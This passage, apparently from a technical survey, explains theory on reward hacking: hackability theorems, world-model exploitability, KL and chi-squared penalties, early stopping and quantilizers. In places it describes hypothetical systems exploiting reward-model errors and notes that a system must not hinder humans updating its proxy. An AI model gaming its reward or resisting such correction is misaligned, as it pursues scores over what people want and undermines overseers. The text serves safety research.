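Their simplest remedy is to limit the system's impact. If the system must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy is the true goal with those attributes held at their starting values, then proxy and goal agree in every state the system can reach, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain (Proposition 2). The system can still use spare resources, such as by moving from (1, 5) to (5, 5), but it can make no gain from (1, 9), where all the budget is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

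The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, a human checks the state of the world and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. Without further assumptions, the human's safest strategy is to switch it off at once (Proposition 3), because the system might drastically reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy and wastes none of the resources this frees. In their Theorem 3, the human builds the proxy from attributes whose sensitivities in the current state are strictly higher than those of all the others. Within some neighbourhood of that state, anything the efficient system does to raise the proxy then also raises the goal. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated updates,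 provided that the system can't leave the neighbourhood between reviews.

Suppose the two-goods world starts at (1, 9) and the system shifts one unit of budget a day to the first good. A human who reviews it daily sees the goal rise from 2.20 to 3.22 over four days, then switches the system off because the goal is now equally sensitive to both goods. A human who reviews it every third day sees (4, 6) on day 3 and lets it continue because the goal is still more sensitive to the first good. By the next review, on day 6, the world is at (7, 3) and the goal has fallen from 3.18 to 3.04. That is still far above its starting value, and the human can now switch the proxy to the second good. If nobody reviews the system, the goal is back at 2.20 on day 8 and falls to −2.30 within another day.

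These results support a limit on how far optimisation can go between corrections, but they don't require a limit on the total amount, since improvement can continue for as long as the human keeps choosing a suitable proxy. To do so, the human has to notice changes in attributes that the proxy omits and know which attributes matter most at the moment. This is less demanding than writing down the whole goal, but still difficult if the omitted attribute is something like community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call extremely hard to measure. The system must also not hinder the human's attempts to change its proxy.

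Updating the proxy alone can stop short of the best state if more attributes tie for most sensitive than one proxy can include. Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each step the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves the others unchanged. For example, suppose three goods start at (1, 2, 7), with a budget of 10 and a logarithmic goal. The first step evens out the first and third goods, giving (4, 2, 4). The next evens out the second good and one of the others, giving (3, 3, 4), and further steps approach the best split of 3.33 each. Convergence to the best state requires the conditions of both remedies, including a system that can hold constant the attributes its proxy leaves out.

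## Is every imperfect reward function open to exploitation?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume a shared budget and a proxy that ignores something people value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that requires neither assumption and covers nearly every proxy that differs from the goal, however small the difference. However, this result is much weaker than a proof that optimising the proxy does harm.

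### Returns and visit counts

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A reward function gives the reward for each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the average total reward the agent collects by following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is below 1.

The visit count of an action in a state is the average number of times the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted in the same way. With γ = 0.9, a robot that charges its battery on the first step and cleans ever after has a visit count of 1 for charging and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for cleaning. If charging earns −1 and cleaning earns 2, the return is −1 + 18 = 17. In general,

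J(π) = the sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F_π(s, a),

where R is the reward function and F_π(s, a) is the visit count. The return is therefore linear in the visit counts, and the proof depends on this.

The goal and the proxy are now both reward functions, with returns J_G and J_M. They are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_M(π′) > J_M(π) and J_G(π′) < J_G(π).

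Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether such a pair of policies exists, because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

Two kinds of proxy are never hackable. An equivalent proxy, such as M = 2G + 3 for a goal G, ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise it.

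### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions whose true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. It ranks them correctly, and its only error is overrating the second action by 0.1.

A policy that takes the first action 55% of the time and the third action 45% of the time has a true value and a proxy score of 0.55. A policy that always takes the second action has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.6. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, so this pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable.

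The same argument works for almost any error. The second action is worth as much as a 50:50 mixture of the best and worst actions under the goal, but as much as a 60:40 mixture under the proxy. The goal ranks every mixture between these two above the second action, and the proxy ranks it below. The proxy avoids this only if it scores the second action at exactly 0.5, and even a score of 0.501 would make it hackable.

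Skalse and colleagues use this idea in a short proof for policies that can depend on past events. If two non-trivial reward functions are not hackable, some policy must be the best under both and another must be the worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by picking one at random at the start and following it throughout. Raising the probability of the best policy raises both returns at a constant rate, so for any other policy, one mixture matches its return under the goal and one matches its return under the proxy. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would have a higher return than the policy under one reward function and a lower return under the other, which would make the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same, so each policy is the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both reward functions.

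### The theorem for large sets of policies

The short proof doesn't cover the many agents that decide based only on the current state. In a hallway, for example, such an agent has to choose left or right again at every step, which leads to different visit counts than choosing once and sticking to it.

Theorem 1 covers these policies too. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are not hackable on it rank all its policies identically. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

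The proof is geometric. Because returns are linear in visit counts, all visit counts with the same goal return lie on a flat surface, and so do all those with the same proxy return. In the three-action example, the policies form a triangle and the surfaces are straight lines across it. For any policy inside the open set, one surface of each kind passes through its visit counts. If the two surfaces cross at an angle, one of the wedges between them has a higher proxy return and a lower goal return than that policy. The open set contains policies in that wedge, so the pair is hackable.

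If the pair is not hackable, the two surfaces must therefore coincide. Flat surfaces of this kind are parallel throughout the space, so the agreement near one policy extends to all policies. Any two policies with the same goal return then also have the same proxy return. Since no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, the rankings are identical.

The argument requires that a small change in visit counts correspond to some small change in the policy. This holds because the visit counts determine the policy. The probability of an action in a state is that action's share of all visits to the state.

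Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. It assumes nothing about how actions change the state, or about the size and distribution of the proxy's errors. The proof relies on linearity. In a forum summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse contrasts reward functions with two functions of a number x. The function tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is zero for negative x and rises for positive x. They never rank two numbers in opposite orders, but ReLU treats all negative numbers as equal and tanh does not. Two non-trivial reward functions can't be related in this way when the agent can choose from all policies.

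The abstract of the original paper omits the case where the proxy and the true reward are equivalent, and says that only a constant reward function cannot be hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats this and infers that any non-trivial proxy can be exploited. But the proxy M = 2G + 3 is non-trivial and safe to optimise, because it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward G.

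Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the maximum also contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies, and so does the set of policies close to a given base policy. Limiting how far training may move from the base model therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

Such a limit can still reduce the possible losses. In the three-action example, no switch that raises the proxy can lower the goal by more than 0.1. Among policies whose proxy score is at least 0.95, the largest possible loss is about 0.0125.

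Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to the policies that a language model can represent, because they contain no open set. There are far more possible texts than parameters, so these policies form only a thin surface in the space of all policies. For infinite policy sets without open subsets, Skalse and colleagues give examples where safe imperfect proxies exist and others where a candidate proxy fails, but no general rule. The local part of the argument still applies. If some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the goal, the pair is hackable. Such a change exists unless the same direction of change raises both the proxy and the goal fastest, which would be very unlikely for a learned reward model.

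### Finite sets and a missing condition

An imperfect proxy can be unhackable if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three rooms, so it has eight policies. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of true reward and proxy is not hackable, because each room the proxy counts is worth as much as the one it omits. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more.

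The first proxy is safe only because the robot can't randomise. If it could, a 10% chance of cleaning the attic would score 0.1 on the proxy and cleaning the kitchen for certain would score 0, but the owner would value the kitchen option ten times as highly as the attic one.

Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room 1 is not hackable on the eight policies. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the first two rooms together score higher than the third but are worth only 2.5.

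Theorem 2 generalises the safe cases. For any finite set of policies and any goal, some non-trivial proxy is neither equivalent to the goal nor hackable. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the goal into its opposite and stop when the first pair of policies ties, just before the two swap places. The reward function at that point loses one of the goal's distinctions between policies but reverses none. For example, if the agent can take only the three pure actions, raising the second action's score from 0.5 to 1 produces the proxy (1, 1, 0).

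Theorem 2, as Skalse and colleagues printed it, requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With just two policies, a reward function must either rank them as the goal does, which makes it equivalent to the goal; rank them the other way round, which makes it hackable; or treat them as equal, which makes it trivial. Larger sets have the same problem if their visit counts lie on a line, because a reward function that ties two policies with different visit counts then ties all of them.

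The missing condition is easy to meet, and the corrected paper's main conclusions don't depend on it. The same exception affects the paper's Corollary 3. According to Corollary 3, if the goal ranks a finite set of two or more policies without ties, there is a non-trivial proxy that differs from the goal only by ranking some of those policies equally. This fails when there are exactly two policies, because a proxy that ranks both equally is trivial.

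Theorem 2 guarantees that a safe imperfect proxy exists, but it doesn't show that any particular proxy is safe. Skalse thinks the theorem is unlikely to help much in practice, because the proof essentially gets its proxy by making a small change to the true reward function, and anyone who could do that would already have that function.

### Hackable is not the same as harmful

The three-action proxy is hackable because some changes of policy raise the average proxy score but lower the average goal. However, the proxy ranks the three actions correctly, so an agent that maximises it takes the first action, which is truly the best. For the same reason, selecting more strictly on proxy score never lowers the average goal, and neither does weakening the KL penalty in training, whatever the base policy.

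The table compares five proxies for the same goal of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Proxy scores | Hackable if the agent can mix actions | Hackable on the three pure actions | Goal when the proxy is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | No | No | 1 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Yes | No | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| 1, 0.6, 1.1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | No | No | Anything from 0 to 1 |

When the agent can mix actions, the second and fourth proxies are both hackable, although maximising one gives the best result and maximising the other gives the worst. The constant proxy is unhackable but useless. Theorem 1 can cover almost every environment and every kind of error because a proxy counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other.

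Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They are less worried about complicated behaviour that would serve the goal well but scores poorly on the proxy, since training is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviour of this kind worries them more, because an agent might learn it early in training, leading developers to trust the proxy before further optimisation made things worse. They suggest weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, or ignoring reversals where the loss is below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which compares the optimised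 policy with a base policy, is also less strict.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three measures of the damage that are easy to confuse. The first is the largest gap between proxy and goal for any available policy, which in the three-action example is 0.1, for the second action. The second is the gap for the policy that optimisation finds, which is zero here. The third is the largest fall in the goal during training, which depends on the training method. It is zero for selection or a KL penalty, but could approach 0.1 for a method that happened to switch from a 60:40 mixture to the second action.

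A proxy error can also slow training without misdirecting it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can stall near a bad output if the proxy scores that output above the policy's current average, even if the best output has the highest score. Someone who stopped training during the stall would get a poor result.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. They propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. (Elsewhere the baseline has meant the average under the base distribution, which can be higher or lower.) The orthogonal value is the expected return if what happens in the world is unrelated to what people want. Formally, the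 states come from the probability distribution with the shortest description, independently of the true reward function.

Their main example is a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. The baseline value comes from that city and the player's further work on it. The orthogonal value might come from a world of randomly chosen blocks, or one of only air. Either is far worse than the city, but better than what a malicious agent could build, such as a city of giant spiders for a player who fears spiders.

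Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In Marklund and colleagues' small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves a value of 7 has done some harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the value people had, and its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

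On this scale, the switch from 0.55 to 0.5 in the three-action example may not be harmful. If leaving the agent switched off is worth 0.3, both policies are better than that. Maximising the fourth proxy in the table gives 0, which is fully catastrophic if the orthogonal value is 0. Marklund and colleagues' definition separates these cases but doesn't predict which one a given proxy will lead to.

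### Does hackability call for a limit?

Skalse and colleagues warn against drawing strong practical conclusions from their theorems, but they argue that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, so developers can't safely optimise them and should validate the resulting policies before deployment. They also conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires restricting the set of possible policies or controlling optimisation, for example by limiting it.

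The advice to validate is sound, but Theorem 1 doesn't show that optimisation needs a limit. The proxy (1, 0.6, 0) is hackable, yet it can be optimised without one. A limit also wouldn't remove hackability, since the theorem applies to policies close to the base policy too. An argument for limiting optimisation has to show that the reversals training is likely to encounter do significant harm, and that the harm grows with further optimisation.

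Their argument about narrow tasks has the same gap. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward function that covers only a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will invariably be hackable with respect to people's broader values. If a reward function can express those values at all, this follows from Theorem 1 for sufficiently large policy sets. But the reversal could be minor, such as a slightly cleaner plate at the expense of a little more noise, or serious, such as a flooded kitchen.

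### Wrong models of the world

A planning agent with the right reward function can still go wrong if it mispredicts what its actions will do. A route planner whose map shows a closed bridge as open will rank the route across it too highly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to such errors. A world model, meaning a model of how actions change the state, is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment.

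Much as with reward functions, a non-trivial world model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless it ranks all the policies as the real environment does. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because the same policy has different visit counts in the model and in reality. The new proof uses how each return responds to small changes in the policy. If some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns must rank all policies alike. This is because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to the whole space. Theorem 1 for reward functions follows as a special case.

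*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds that Theorem 2 has no counterpart for finite sets of policies, so a safe imperfect world model is not guaranteed to exist. The counterexample has two states and three policies, one of which earns a reward at every step, one sometimes and one never. Every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, so no safe model with a different ranking exists, but no model can mislead the agent either. It remains unknown whether some simple condition guarantees safe imperfect models on finite sets.

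The paper then allows for small errors, which makes a positive result possible. A world model is ε-exploitable if it reverses some pair of policies and the difference between them exceeds ε both in the model and in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most that the model and reality can differ on the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead the agent plans, and is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. No such reversal is possible if the effective horizon is at most

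H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

The proof starts from a known bound B on the difference between any policy's predicted and real returns. If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and their predicted returns and real returns each differ by more than ε, the prediction errors for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so B must exceed ε. Setting B = ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

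With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, δ has to be about 0.0001. It has to be this small partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as total returns grow. If the tolerance is a tenth of the highest possible return, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ), or about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and 112 for δ = 0.001.

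Unlike Theorem 1, this result accounts for the size of the errors. It also supports limiting how far ahead an agent plans, although a longer horizon isn't necessarily unsafe for a given model. Under the guarantee, a policy that the model rates higher can still be worse in reality by as much as 2ε. The main obstacle to using the result is that δ depends on the model's worst error anywhere. A model that is completely wrong about one rare situation has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of only 1 + ε steps, even if all its other predictions are perfect.

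## Which limits on optimisation come with a mathematical guarantee?

Keeping a trained policy close to its base policy can limit the damage from optimising an imperfect proxy, but it can't make the proxy unhackable. How much protection it gives depends on how developers measure closeness and on what they know beforehand, for example about the tails of the error distribution.

For any output x, let w(x) = π(x)/π₀(x), the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the trained policy's outputs. Other limits restrict the average or the largest value of w. If training raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in 100, w is 10,000 but ln w is only 9.2, so a KL penalty does little to discourage the change.

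### KL penalties

Suppose the error in a reward model's scores exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average error is 2, and errors beyond a threshold t average 2t. Now suppose a policy produces errors beyond t with probability 10/t instead of 1/t², and makes everything else slightly rarer to compensate. Since 10/t × 2t = 20, the average score rises by about 20 for any large t. The KL cost is approximately

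(10/t) × (ln(10t) − 1),

which is 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. The same gain costs less and less as the outputs responsible for it become rarer and more extreme.

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution. For any target average, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some distribution reaches the target within the limit. Moving probability c/t beyond t produces a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(ξ > t)). If the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

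Their Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. It relies on the text changing only when the model adds a word-piece, and on the score depending only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another, then derives the probabilities the model must give each next word-piece to produce this distribution.

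Theorem 2 shows that if the goal has a light tail, a small KL divergence can raise its average only slightly. For a normally distributed goal, a KL divergence of d nats can move the average by at most √(2d) standard deviations, which is 0.4 for 0.08 nats and 0.017 for 0.00015 nats. Together, the theorems show that the proxy score can grow arbitrarily high while the goal ends up no higher than the base model's.

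The goal could also end up lower. If it has a heavy tail of disasters, Theorem 1 applies to the losses, and a policy with almost no KL divergence can have an enormous average loss. A cap on KL therefore protects the goal only if disasters have a light tail, and even then the protection may be weak. At 10 nats, roughly the maximum in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, a normally distributed goal could fall by 4.5 standard deviations.

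These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. With heavy-tailed errors, no best policy exists for any β, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence could shrink towards zero, but they think it more likely that score and KL both grow without limit, in which case the goal might grow too. Training also has to encounter the extreme outputs. In the example with t = 1,000,000, these occur once in a trillion samples from the base policy, so a billion samples would have about a 0.1% chance of including one.

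Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed level. They imagine a system that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits use more of the KL budget, so the system has to use less of it elsewhere. Once the exploits score very highly, the system loses less reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by exploiting errors less often.

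Capping the score of each output prevents unlimited gains of this kind, but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

Theorem 4 is the earlier positive result that light-tailed errors let the average goal grow without limit as β shrinks. The printed theorem omits the condition that the errors must be independent of the goal, although the surrounding text includes it. The printed proof also assumes an infinite average that it should prove. The earlier argument, which splits e^(M/β) into two factors, still establishes the conclusion for errors such as normal ones.

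Independence is essential. Take the earlier example in which half the options are good (G = 1) and half bad (G = 0), with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. Under the best policy for a given β, the odds that an option is good are

e^(1/β − 3/(2β²)).

The chance of a good option rises to 0.54 at β = 3, returns to 0.5 at β = 1.5 and falls to 0.02 at β = 0.5. It drops below the baseline after training has used only 0.56 nats. Kwa and colleagues say independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, so the light tails they measured in reward models aren't enough to guarantee a good outcome.

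### Penalties on what a policy visits

A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Over a long task, policies that choose almost the same actions can reach very different states. Suppose one action leads to a bad state that can't be undone, and the base policy takes it once in 1,000 steps. Raising this to once in 100 steps adds 0.014 nats per step to the KL divergence, but it raises the chance of reaching the bad state within 100 steps from 10% to 63%.

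Laidlaw and colleagues give a realistic example from their blood glucose simulator, in which one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy counted the cost of insulin. Its choices were close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. They prove in Theorem A.5 that penalties on differences between action probabilities can't rule out such failures in general. For nearly any such penalty and any correlation between proxy and goal, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalised score but does worse than the base policy on the goal.

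They propose penalising differences in visit counts instead, here scaled to add up to one. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of w − 1 over the trained policy's visits. In the example with 1/t² errors, outputs beyond t have w = 10t and make up 10/t of those visits, so χ² is about 100 whether t is 1,000 or 1,000,000, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows.

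Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let g_M and g_G be the rise in average proxy reward and average true reward compared with the base policy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 is

g_G ≥ (g_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

To prove it, they standardise both rewards and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy's average, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

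For example, suppose r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and the proxy gains 0.4 standard deviations. The remainder can account for at most 0.3 of that gain, so the true reward gains at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If r stays the same but χ² is 1 and the proxy gains 0.5, the remainder can account for up to 0.6, so the theorem does not rule out a loss of true reward.

The bound does not require independence, but the gain it guarantees shrinks quickly as selection gets stricter. In the earlier normal example, where goal and error vary equally and r is 0.71, keeping the top half guarantees a gain of 0.13 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.56. The guaranteed gain falls to zero when about the top fifth is kept. At the top 1%, the theorem allows a loss of up to 6.2 standard deviations, although the actual gain is 1.88.

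The theorem also requires that the trained policy never do anything the base policy never does, so it gives no guarantee for a new behaviour, even one that would be better by every standard. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases, using only behaviours the base policy already shows, where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. Someone who maximises the bound in these cases keeps the base policy or gets one that is at least as good.

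They compared penalties in the four settings described earlier and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts | Training on the true reward |
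|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The chi-squared penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose setting but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic setting. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalties on visit counts and on actions are the same, so the only difference in that row is between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on visit counts and on actions to diverge for models that use tools or hold longer conversations.

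The results are probably better than developers could achieve in practice, because they use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that developers don't know the true reward, so they couldn't choose the weight this way. The same paper found that policies trained with the chi-squared penalty still did some things the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate w with a second neural network, which had too little training to penalise such behaviour properly.

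### The worst case for a given correlation

*Robust Optimization* replaces the single proxy with the set of all reward functions that have correlation r with it under the base policy, and trains for the worst of them. For a policy with proxy gain g_M, the worst possible change in true reward is

r × g_M − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g_M²).

This is exact when the set includes every reward function with that correlation. In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, it gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. For the top 1% in the normal example, it allows a loss of 4.9 instead of 6.2.

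However, the sharper formula doesn't certify any additional policies as better than the base policy. Both formulas are positive exactly when g_M > √((1 − r²) × χ²). If a policy fails this test, some true reward with the given correlation makes it no better than the base policy. Certifying more policies therefore requires knowing more than the correlation.

In the experiments, policies trained for the worst case had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward. Because the value of r wasn't known, the researchers tried several values in each setting and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to choose r.

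Developers could estimate r by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is easier than measuring behaviour that hasn't occurred yet, but a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose the goal has variance 1 and the proxy is perfect except on one output in 100,000, which it overrates by 1,000. The true correlation is about 0.3, but a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing the error, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.

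### Stopping early

Another approach is to stop training before performance on the true goal starts to fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometry of visit counts to work out when to stop. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases in a fixed direction through it.

In two dimensions, the problem can be pictured as a walk across a field. The proxy rises fastest to the north and the goal rises fastest to the north-east, each by 1 per metre. To raise the proxy as fast as possible, the walker heads due north, which also raises the goal by 0.71 per metre. The walker then meets a fence that runs 30° north of west. Following it still raises the proxy by 0.5 per metre, but the goal now falls by 0.26 per metre because the path leads mostly west.

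The fence represents a constraint on what policies can do. In the middle of the solid, raising the proxy also raises the goal as long as the angle between them is below 90°. Once training reaches a face, it can continue only along that face, and the goal may fall. Each new face changes the direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the path of steepest ascent, the proxy rises less per unit of distance after every turn, which makes a fall in the goal more likely as training goes on.

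Their stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its gain in the steepest direction. With θ = 45° the cut-off in the field is 0.71, so the walker stops at the fence. With θ = 20° it is 0.34, and the walker can safely carry on, because every goal within 20° of north still rises along the fence. (The printed pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary have it right.)

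The rule is exact in that if the gain is below the cut-off, some goal within the angle θ would fall, but most of the other possible goals may still be rising. If the goal in the field increased towards the north-west instead, following the fence would raise it by 0.97 per metre, and stopping would forgo that increase.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of reward functions at various angles to each other and increased the optimisation pressure in steps. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure counts falls of any size from the peak, so the final policies weren't necessarily worse than the starting policy.

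The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Karwowski and colleagues call this loss somewhat surprising and recommend the method when avoiding a fall is essential. About four in five runs had no fall to prevent, so stopping early often reduced the reward without any benefit.

The stopping rule has the same mathematical form as the test based on correlation. If r is treated as the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive when the proxy's gain per unit of √χ² exceeds that sine. One difference is that Karwowski and colleagues compare each policy with the one before it, so their rule protects gains already made, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compare with the base policy, so their bound allows earlier gains to disappear.

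The two methods also weight behaviour differently. Chi-squared weights states and actions by how often the base policy visits them, so developers can estimate r from ordinary behaviour. The angle θ gives rare behaviour as much weight as common behaviour. For a language model, θ would depend mostly on countless strings of gibberish, which makes it hard to estimate or even interpret. If developers choose θ too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the result can be as bad as without early stopping.

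### Choosing at random from the top fraction

A simpler limit, the "quantilizer", requires no knowledge of how the proxy relates to the goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, motivates the idea with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

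A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction α and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. No option becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before, so for any cost c that is never negative,

average cost after selection = Σ π(x) × c(x) ≤ Σ (π₀(x)/α) × c(x) = (average cost before) / α.

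If the average cost is 0.001 under the trusted distribution and α is 1%, the average cost after selection is at most 0.1.

The tail theorems describe this same selection procedure, but the 1/α bound holds for every tail and every kind of dependence between error and goal. It holds even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example in which the average goal falls without limit. The baseline there is −1, so the average goal among the top fraction α can't be lower than −1/α.

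The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options, and the only disastrous one has the highest proxy score. Choosing at random from the top 1%, which is 10 options, gives a chance of disaster of exactly 0.1. Choosing from the top 0.1% makes disaster certain.

A quantilizer also has the highest average proxy score of any method that keeps w at or below 1/α, because it gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows. The table compares this limit with the others for a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance under the base distribution. Each limit is set to the value that a quantilizer reaches when it keeps the top 1%.

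| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 0.32 |
| Largest value of w | 100 | 0.10 |

These limits differ more when disasters can be of any size. If costs are heavy-tailed, a limit on KL does not bound the average cost. A limit on chi-squared bounds it only if the costs have a known, finite variance. A limit on w bounds it given only the average cost under the trusted distribution.

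Capping the score can give training with a KL penalty a similar guarantee. If scores lie between 0 and R, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised score multiplies any output's probability by at most e^(R/β), so average harm rises by at most that factor. With scores up to 5, the factor is about 12 for β = 2 and 148 for β = 1. The guarantee applies to this exact maximiser, which real training may not reach.

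### Best-of-n sampling

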